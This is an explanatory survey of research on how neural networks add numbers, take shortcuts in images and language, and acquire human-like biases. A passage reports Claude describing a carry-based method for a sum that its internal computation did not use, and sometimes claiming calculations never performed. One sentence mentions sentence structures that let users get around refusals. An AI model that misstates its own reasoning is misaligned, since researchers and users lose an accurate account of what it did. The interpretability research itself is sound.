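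The size path is a heuristic because it ignores the exact digits. Combining its estimate with the exact last digit gives an exact answer. Like a parallel shortcut, this method avoids working through the columns in order.

The model also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 when the text doesn't write out a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

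### The model's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote in its training text. It learned to calculate them through training that adjusted its weights until its predictions were right. As a result, its explanation sounds human but describes a different procedure from the one the model uses. A researcher who wants to know which shortcuts a model uses therefore can't rely on asking it.

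People have a similar problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the faces before asking them to justify their choice. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

The mismatch between explanation and computation also occurs outside addition, but not on every problem. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched features that the researchers found inside it. For the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is a study of whether training can make such explanations more accurate.

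Steps that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two to six digits. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points after the last stage, reinforcement learning, but the gains at the two earlier stages were not statistically significant. Steps written by the final version also helped the earlier versions more than steps from those versions did. When Dalton blocked the model's attention to sentences that applied a carry, its subsequent predictions changed more in the second and third versions than in the first. Carrying can therefore become part of the procedure the model actually uses when it writes out reasoning before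 answering.

Dalton had less success with carries inside the forward pass. A simple classifier could read them from the model's internal activity, but changing that activity rarely changed the answer in the right way. The better of two methods for swapping carries worked in only 12.5 per cent of cases. The model may not use a separate carry internally, or the methods may have missed it.

### Many narrow rules or one method

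Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four models with between 6 billion and 70 billion weights. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of these neurons each followed their own narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Together the rules favour 158, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

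Rules of this sort matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons. Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and generally had less effect on other problems. The model could still solve many of the problems the rule applied to because other rules supported the same answer. More rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

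A more orderly picture comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all three represent a number $a$ approximately by these quantities:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The first quantity places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that takes $T$ numbers to go round. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

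Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with $T = 10$, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the turns add up to 0.95, so even a slightly imprecise reading gives the sum's approximate size.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from GPT-J's internal activity, the model's addition worsened about as much as when they removed the whole representation of the number. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines two helices into one, and the helix had less influence in Llama than in GPT-J or Pythia. Llama was the most accurate of the three on sums of two numbers below 100, getting 98.0 per cent right, compared with 80.5 for GPT-J and 77.2 for Pythia.

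These two accounts differ more over what counts as an algorithm than over the evidence. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as a narrow rule on its own or as part of a clock that includes its neighbours. Claude's two paths could likewise be a rough estimate of the sum and a reading of the ten-number circle.

Three small Llama models have learned something more general than a list of sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that they use many of the same neurons whether arithmetic is written as symbols, word problems or computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

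### Months as numbers

Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition mechanism for questions that don't look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as what month comes six months after August. In one forward pass, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle have found the answer by moving halfway around it.

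Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the interpretability company where the work took place, shows how the model breaks up the sum. Each circle handles only the remainder after dividing by its own period:

| Circle | August (8) | Six months | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The model calculates these at the same time, along with larger circles that distinguish 14 from 4 or 24.

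Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model computes 14 as an intermediate step by copying part of its internal activity from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model then gave the sum they expected, or that sum plus 100. This worked even for many month questions that the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", for instance, it could compute 30 but then fail to convert it into a month.

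The model's accuracy on ordinary addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

The smaller circles make up for imprecise readings of the larger ones, even though a number's last digit already determines whether it is odd or even. When the researchers switched off the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers. A person would find it tedious to check the same sum several times, but a model can do the checks in parallel without using another layer.

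The route through base ten is harder to explain as a way to save serial steps, because adding directly on a circle of twelve would avoid converting the month to a number and back. Goodfire suggests that a model with a limited number of weights benefits from reusing one mechanism for several tasks. The scarce resource would then be what the model can learn and store. The evidence comes from a single model, though, and Feucht and colleagues could change its answers by altering the circles directly only when they made the circles ten times their natural size.

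### Carries from too far away

Models usually write numbers from left to right, so they produce the first digit of a sum before the digits whose carries can change it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that models deal with this by looking only one column ahead. This is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 carries whatever happens in the units. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and carry only because 7 + 5 carries into them, so a model that ignores the units has to guess the first digit.

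This is a heuristic in the strict sense, and usually a good one. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time when adding two three-digit numbers, but they treat every total of the tens digits as equally common. The most common total is 9, which occurs in one sum out of ten, so the figure should be about 95 per cent. Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2 per cent, Mistral-7B 94.0 and Gemma-2-9B 98.8.

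The errors came mainly in sums whose tens digits add up to 9, as the heuristic predicts. Baeumel and colleagues also replaced Gemma-2-9B's activity for the tens digit with activity from a sum that carries. The probability of the original first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, made similar errors at the boundaries between groups of digits, even in a version with 70 billion weights.

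But the models do use the units digits to some extent. A model that used only the tens digits couldn't distinguish 147 + 255, which needs a carry into the hundreds, from 256 + 142, which doesn't, so its accuracies on the two kinds of sum could add up to at most 100 per cent. Mistral got 77 per cent of the first kind and 71 per cent of the second entirely right, and Gemma-2-9B got 94 and 80 per cent.

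Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a better explanation. They studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B and concluded that the model makes a continuous but slightly noisy estimate of how much is coming from the right. For the hundreds column of a three-digit sum, the exact value is

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{total of the tens digits}}{10} + \frac{\text{total of the units digits}}{100}$$

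and the carry is $\Phi$ rounded down.

| Sum | $\Phi$ | Correct carry |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 256 + 142 | 0.98 | 0 |

A little noise doesn't matter in the first sum but can easily change the carry in the other two. This would explain why sums like those two are hard, and why models still do better than guessing on them.

Larger models make the same kind of mistake on much longer sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces most of their errors to borderline carries or misaligned digits: 87.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

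### Are scarce serial steps the reason?

People use some of the same methods in mental arithmetic. Many know the sums of single digits by heart, and someone adding 36 and 59 might well estimate the total before working out the last digit. But a person would probably do these steps one after the other, and has to remember the first result while working on the second. Someone adding 147 and 255 can also work out the units before saying "four hundred", whereas a model without reasoning tokens has to produce the first digit after a single forward pass.

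Lookup and parallel paths fit the third prediction, about scarce serial steps, but they support it only weakly because researchers found them by looking inside models and did not derive them from the number of layers. Adding two-digit numbers by the school method takes only a few consecutive steps, and these models have dozens of layers. The Dallas example shows that a model can take consecutive steps in a forward pass, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that information about a sum develops in ordered stages across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Limited depth alone therefore doesn't explain why the models don't carry digits.

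The circles may also come from the text that models learn from. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in recurrent networks and in older word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The same periods appear in the text itself, in how often each number occurs. People write in base ten and presumably favour round numbers, so even this unfamiliar way of adding may owe something to human habits. Architecture also matters, since a simple classifier could work out a number's last digit quite reliably from a transformer's representations, but not from those of an older kind of recurrent network trained on the same text.

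The fourth prediction, about storing answers that many copies will use, fits the evidence somewhat better. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 is useful in sums, citations and tables, and a model answering the month questions reused stored machinery even though this took extra steps.

All these mechanisms were found in mostly small models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models can do much harder arithmetic without written steps, and they may use different methods. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gets 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right. A direct test of the third prediction would be to train otherwise similar models with different numbers of layers on the same text and trace how each one adds. If serial steps are what matters, the shallow models should rely on parallel paths more than the deep ones do, especially in long sums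 where a carry has to pass through many columns.

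## Shortcut learning in image and language models compared with human shortcuts

The arithmetic shortcuts inside language models work because of facts about numbers, which don't change. Other shortcuts depend on facts about the training data and fail when the data change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define these shortcuts by the kinds of examples they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both but fails on examples that differ systematically from them. The intended rule works on all three kinds.

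In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions rather than their appearance. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the pictures didn't show which rule the researchers wanted.

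Shortcut learning also occurs in animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

### Why training favours the easy feature

When several features predict the answer, which one a network uses depends only partly on how reliable each one is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, or how often it indicates the right answer, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input.

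Training changes each weight according to how much the change would reduce the error. If a feature is large in the input, a small change in weight reduces the error a lot, so the network learns that feature first. That leaves less error to correct, so the network may never fully learn features that take longer to learn.

Hermann and colleagues built data sets with two features. The "core" feature indicated the right answer 90 per cent of the time. In one setting, the other feature did so only 85 per cent of the time but was 64 times as large in the input. Networks relied on this second feature more than the statistically best classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Purely linear models showed little of it. In a similar test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the answer, an image network favoured the larger object even when it was the less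 reliable guide.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a network could get a perfect score from any one of 250 features, one simple and 249 complex, but used only the simple one. This is evidence against the second prediction, that models should weigh many cues at once. But the evidence is weak, because a network that already has a perfect cue gains no accuracy from another.

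Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple features comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an argument that networks with random weights already have this preference, which would mean that the training procedure can't fully explain it.

### Cheap to learn and cheap to run

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the choice between features into a calculation that looks much like the resource-rational formula. With $N$ training examples, an ideal learner picks the rule $p$ that minimises

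$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

$L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits the learner needs per example because the rule's predictions are worse than the best possible ones.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut has the lower total, at 600 bits compared with 1,200. The totals are equal at 2,500 examples, and with more examples than that the better rule has the lower total.

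Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as above or below 5, and the digit's colour also helped to predict the answer. Networks with little data used colour and networks with more data used shape. Across many versions of this task and a related one, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually. In the related task, each picture also carried a small watermark that helped to predict the answer but took many examples to learn. There, more data eventually moved the network away from the digit's shape and towards the watermarks, so collecting more data can introduce a shortcut as well as remove one.

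The cost term in this formula measures how hard a rule is to learn, which is quite different from how much computation it takes to apply. Marty and colleagues estimate this difficulty from how badly a network predicts while it is still learning the rule, so a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples. Someone who uses take-the-best saves a little effort on every decision, whereas a network that recognises cats by their fur instead of their outline still runs all its layers each time, so any saving comes during training.

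Reasoning tokens may blur this distinction, since a model that writes out its reasoning could use fewer tokens by skipping steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found that small models skipped intermediate steps more when a problem contained a feature that hinted at the answer.

### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison between human and machine shortcuts. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern meant to limit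 further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Local detail was a good guide to the right label in the training data. A network that processed images only in patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the overall shape, still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81 per cent of the time. The architecture was the same, so the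 preference for texture must have depended heavily on the data.

Later work has put the experiment in doubt. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. After the same shuffling, people kept 76 per cent and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 per cent, so the basic network's training accounted for much of its gap with people.

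They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as contours and parts. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by their own measure a nearly identical filter left about half the texture. But the shuffled images kept all their texture, and the basic network could make little use of it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the original score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20. They built a test that presents clear shapes and clear textures separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 had practically no preference on this test, with a texture score of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. The more accurate networks were better at using both cues, which fits the second prediction much better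 than the case of the 249 ignored features. However, shape and texture never disagree in this test, so it shows which cues a model can use but not which one it follows when they conflict.

### Newer vision models

Models have come to rely more on shape since 2018. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision models. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested the original pictures on vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. When these models picked from a list of labels, they chose shape between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent of the time. Rewording the request alone could lower that share to 49 per cent or raise it to 72, so information about both cues evidently reaches the language model. The systems tested, which included GPT-4V, are now old, and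 newer ones may score differently.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed people and models an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and asked whether the name still applied. Both groups kept the name less often after a change of shape than after a change of texture. But the models kept it too often overall, including for altered objects where people rejected it.

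This likeness could come from human language. Children rely on shape when they learn what new words refer to, so the captions people write may teach a model to sort things by shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks relied mainly on texture, and that adding language to their training markedly increased their reliance on shape. Language can't be necessary, though, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that networks also come to rely on shape when their visual experience is modelled on human development. Human-like experience can therefore produce a human-like preference in very different hardware.

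A model can prefer shape and still make different mistakes from people. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they would agree on 68 per cent of images by chance, so actual agreement of 84 per cent, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, would give a score of 0.5. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses distorted images, found scores between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that earlier low scores came partly from differences in overall accuracy, so some of the shortfall may be an artefact.

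Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with part of this problem by grouping distortions according to how hard people found them, and by using agreement between people as the benchmark for models. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. CNNs resembled people fairly well on mildly distorted images and hardly at all on severely distorted ones. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

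### Surface cues in language

Natural language inference tests measure whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on many of them by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This rule fails on "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this rule and two narrower ones, which accept any unbroken run of words from the first sentence or any complete phrase within it. They wrote a test full of cases where these rules give wrong answers, and BERT, a leading language model at the time, did very poorly on it.

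Today's models should have no trouble with the nurse and the driver, but subtler cues can still mislead language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models had learned to associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and that users could use this to get around refusals. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, this explanation is speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm what was in the training data. They didn't test reasoning models.

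*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which trained agents by reinforcement learning to answer questions using web search or Python code. During training, some factual questions carried an arbitrary label related to searching. When the same label appeared on maths problems, where searching was no use, measured search use rose by 39.2 points on one test and 19.9 on another. Labels related to code, attached to maths problems in training, had almost no effect on one set of factual questions and raised Python use by at most 3.8 points on another. The imbalance in the training data was identical in both cases, so a correlation in the data doesn't always become a shortcut.

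Models can also memorise the answers to test problems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models score higher on published maths problems than on equivalent unpublished ones. A student who memorises a chapter has the same advantage in an exam.

### What people find easy

Human perception has shortcuts that fail in much the same way. Most people see a shaded disc as a bump if it is lighter at the top and as a dent if it is lighter at the bottom, because the visual system interprets shading as if light came from above. Outdoors it nearly always does, but the shortcut can fail in a photograph of a scene lit by a lamp on the floor. Because the shortcut comes from the environment, a machine that learned from outdoor scenes might well share it.

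Texture seems to have been the easier cue for early networks and shape the easier cue for people. Texture repeats across an object, so small filters can detect it in many places, whereas a network has to combine distant parts of the image to get an outline. People see the same object from different distances and in different light, which changes its fine detail more than its outline, so their experience perhaps makes shape easier to learn. People also seem to use shape quickly once they have learned it. They chose it almost every time after seeing an image for 300 milliseconds, which would be odd if shape took much longer to process than texture. The experiment didn't test longer viewing times, so we can't tell whether the time limit affected their choices.

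Xu and colleagues found that people tend to get the same mildly distorted images wrong, often with the same wrong answer. As the distortion gets worse, their errors have less in common. A shared error suggests that something in the image misled everyone, while an error that only one person makes may just be a guess.

Reading is a better example of a human shortcut that saves effort each time. Given "While Anna dressed the baby slept", many readers come away believing that Anna dressed the baby, although the grammar implies that she dressed herself. Psychologists call this "good-enough" reading. The reader starts to build one meaning, runs into trouble at "slept", and doesn't fully go back and repair it. BERT's word-overlap rule also ignored grammar, but for a different reason. A reader with more time can reread the sentence, whereas BERT had already run all its layers and had no further step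 to take. (Experimenters can also put newer language models under load and see how they read such sentences.)

### Good policy or plain failure

Marty and colleagues say that even memorising the training examples is "the *rational* solution" when there are too few of them to justify learning a more structured rule. A sceptic could take nearly the opposite view. If a developer wants a network to recognise cats and it learns to recognise fur instead, calling the result rational makes an ordinary defect sound respectable.

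The two features in Hermann and colleagues' experiment show how much of this is a real disagreement. From the features' reliabilities of 90 and 85 per cent and the correlation used in the experiment, one can calculate how often different weightings would be right, first on data like the training data and then on data where the shortcut feature is wrong as often as it was right in training.

| Weighting | Data like the training data | Shortcut feature reversed |
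|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best for the training data | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| Both features equally | 90.2% | 55.4% |

The best policy for the training data makes some use of the shortcut and performs worse when conditions change. This isn't a defect in a learner that has only seen the training data, because bounded optimality is always relative to an environment, and the developer tests the network in a different environment from the one it was trained in. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) similarly say that such networks do generalise, but not in the intended direction.

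Equal weighting is harder to defend because it does worse even on familiar data. The gap there is half a percentage point, which an ordinary test could easily miss, but it is much larger after the reversal. Hermann and colleagues' networks also relied on the shortcut more than the best policy did. That policy is just a weighted sum, so the networks could have run it with the same layers and in the same time. They therefore weren't bounded-optimal even in their own training environment.

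The shortcut could still be defended on the grounds that the core feature was harder to learn. Marty and colleagues' results suggest that this difficulty predicts which feature a network uses. But they measured it on networks trained in the same way, so it describes what is hard for such networks to learn without showing that the effort saved was worth the loss. When many copies share what one network learns, training on a few thousand extra examples would often be worthwhile. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, the core feature was hard to learn only because it was small in the input, and rescaling the input would have fixed that with almost no effort.

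## Whether language models' human-like biases come from human text

Language models learn from human text, so they could have picked up their human-like biases by copying people. That can't explain the bias in Hermann and colleagues' networks, which learned from artificial data.

### Three explanations

Many researchers suspect that language models pick up human-like biases by imitating human text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reason in *CogBias* that human biases pervade training text, so models may learn people's reasoning shortcuts along with their language. If so, models should err in the same direction as people, even where the right answer would take no more work. A model whose training text doesn't show a particular bias shouldn't have it.

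Limited computation could also explain these biases. A model may be unable to work out the exact answer in the steps it has, so it uses a heuristic, as people do according to resource-rational analysis. If so, the bias should appear even in models trained without any human judgments, and it should shrink when the model gets more computation or an easier problem. Where a model's computational limits differ from a person's, its biases should differ too.

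McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, propose a third explanation, that models tend to predict likely text. ("Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.) They expected a model to do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, and when the task is common in its training text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent of the time when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, but it failed with 7/5 and 31, although a person with a pencil would find the two calculations about equally hard.

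A language model can pick up human errors by imitation only if its training text contains them, but predicting likely text could cause errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Favouring answers that are common in text can be a good policy in the environment that produced the habit. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Suppose a model cannot tell 29 letters from 30, and 30 is four times as common in text. Answering 30 would be right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary text, but only half the time in an experiment that uses both lengths equally often.

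Reasoning tokens reduced the problem but did not remove it, at least at first. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It usually did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but it did worse on the rare ones when the researchers made the tasks harder.

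### From GPT-3 to current models

Early tests seemed to support the idea that language models' biases come from imitating human text. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 a set of classic psychology problems and found several human-like errors. One was the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the original problem, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues then found that some of the intuitive errors of earlier models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the reported errors on the classic tests.

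Recent models err less than people on several measures. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison of conjunction errors between people and GPT-5. The other figures below come from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which tested Jev, a system that takes questions in ordinary language but returns choices and probabilities instead of text.

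| Test | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that break the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% (GPT-5) |
| Choosing the safe option, outcomes described as gains | 72% | 100% (Jev) |
| Choosing the safe option, same outcomes described as losses | 22% | 97% (Jev) |
| Extra prison time after a dice total of 9 instead of 3 | 2.53 months | 0.30 months (Jev) |

But Jev's good results depended on familiar wording. It answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 attempts, but answered an edited version wrongly in all 500, with about 95 per cent average confidence in the wrong answer. On 30 further conjunction problems, it broke the rule in 54 per cent of responses. Jev's choices also make the framing result look more solid than it is. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points in the original problem, but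 lowered it by 11 in an edited one.

The classic problems are nearly useless for testing imitation. Text that describes the Linda problem usually goes on to explain the conjunction fallacy, so a model that imitates this text will get the problem right. Both errors and correct answers are more informative on new problems.

Jhang wrote new problems for several of the tests and gave them to current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models combined base rates with test results almost perfectly, but these problems stated every number, which made them closer to a calculation than to Tversky and Kahneman's sketch of Dick. Jhang also tested hindsight bias with published problems, telling the models an outcome and asking how probable it had seemed beforehand, which people usually overestimate. All three models gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than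 when they didn't know it, perhaps because the instruction to disregard it made them overcorrect.

The strength of anchoring varied widely between models. Random anchors shifted estimates by about 95 per cent of the proportional distance between the anchors for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and by about 4 per cent for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models learned from human text, so imitation alone doesn't explain the difference.

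Other errors remain common even in models that make few conjunction errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) found conjunction errors in at most 10 per cent of English test items for five recent models. But the same models put probabilities in the wrong order in 28 to 33 per cent of comparisons where the probability should have risen or fallen steadily with the dose.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models typically exaggerate human biases and add new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models. It also says many biases grow with each generation of models, which is hard to reconcile with results on the classic tests. Models that imitate human text can still exaggerate its biases. If 60 per cent of the people in the training text make an error, a model that always gives the most common answer will make it every time.

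### Swapping the instruction data

If biases come from human text, they could enter in pretraining or in instruction tuning, which often uses answers that people wrote. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two stages. They used two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B (7 billion weights) and T5-11B (11 billion). Each already had an instruction-tuned version, OLMo's made with the Tulu-2 collection and T5's with Flan. They tuned both pretrained models on both collections, which they call cross-tuning. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which affect such things as the order of the training examples, to produce twelve models.

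To save money, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Models tuned this way on their original collections kept at least 85 per cent of the improvement from full tuning on a general test of knowledge.

The researchers then tested 32 biases, comparing each model's answers with and without something that should trigger the bias. To test anchoring, they asked the model what share to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether the share would be more than 74 per cent. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant a shift in the expected direction.

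Some scores changed a lot from one seed to another, so the main comparison used each model's whole pattern of scores. The question was whether models resembled those with the same pretraining or those with the same instruction data. A standard measure of grouping is the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is a model's average distance from the other models in its group, and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and separate, and a score near 0 means there is little grouping.

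| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

An algorithm given no information about the models' training also grouped them by pretrained model, with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on the instruction datasets Tulu-2 or ShareGPT.

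Pretraining evidently matters more than instruction data, but a score of 0.104 is low, and the groups overlap a good deal. The pretrained models also showed little bias before tuning. On the three measures reported for this stage, OLMo scored 0.00, 0.04 and 0.00 before its original tuning, and −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53 afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which tuning then brings out. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for opinions. In Olmo-3-7B, most of the biases that survived rewording were already present after pretraining, while more superficial ones kept growing in later stages.

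### Why the result doesn't prove imitation

Models with the same pretraining share an architecture, a size, a training objective and a way of splitting text into tokens, as well as the human text they were trained on. Any of these could produce a similar pattern of biases. OLMo was trained to predict the next token, while T5 has a different architecture and was trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The versions of Llama 2 and Mistral in the study are more alike. Both have about 7 billion weights and were trained to predict the next token, so size and objective are unlikely to explain differences between their biases, but their architectures still differ in detail.

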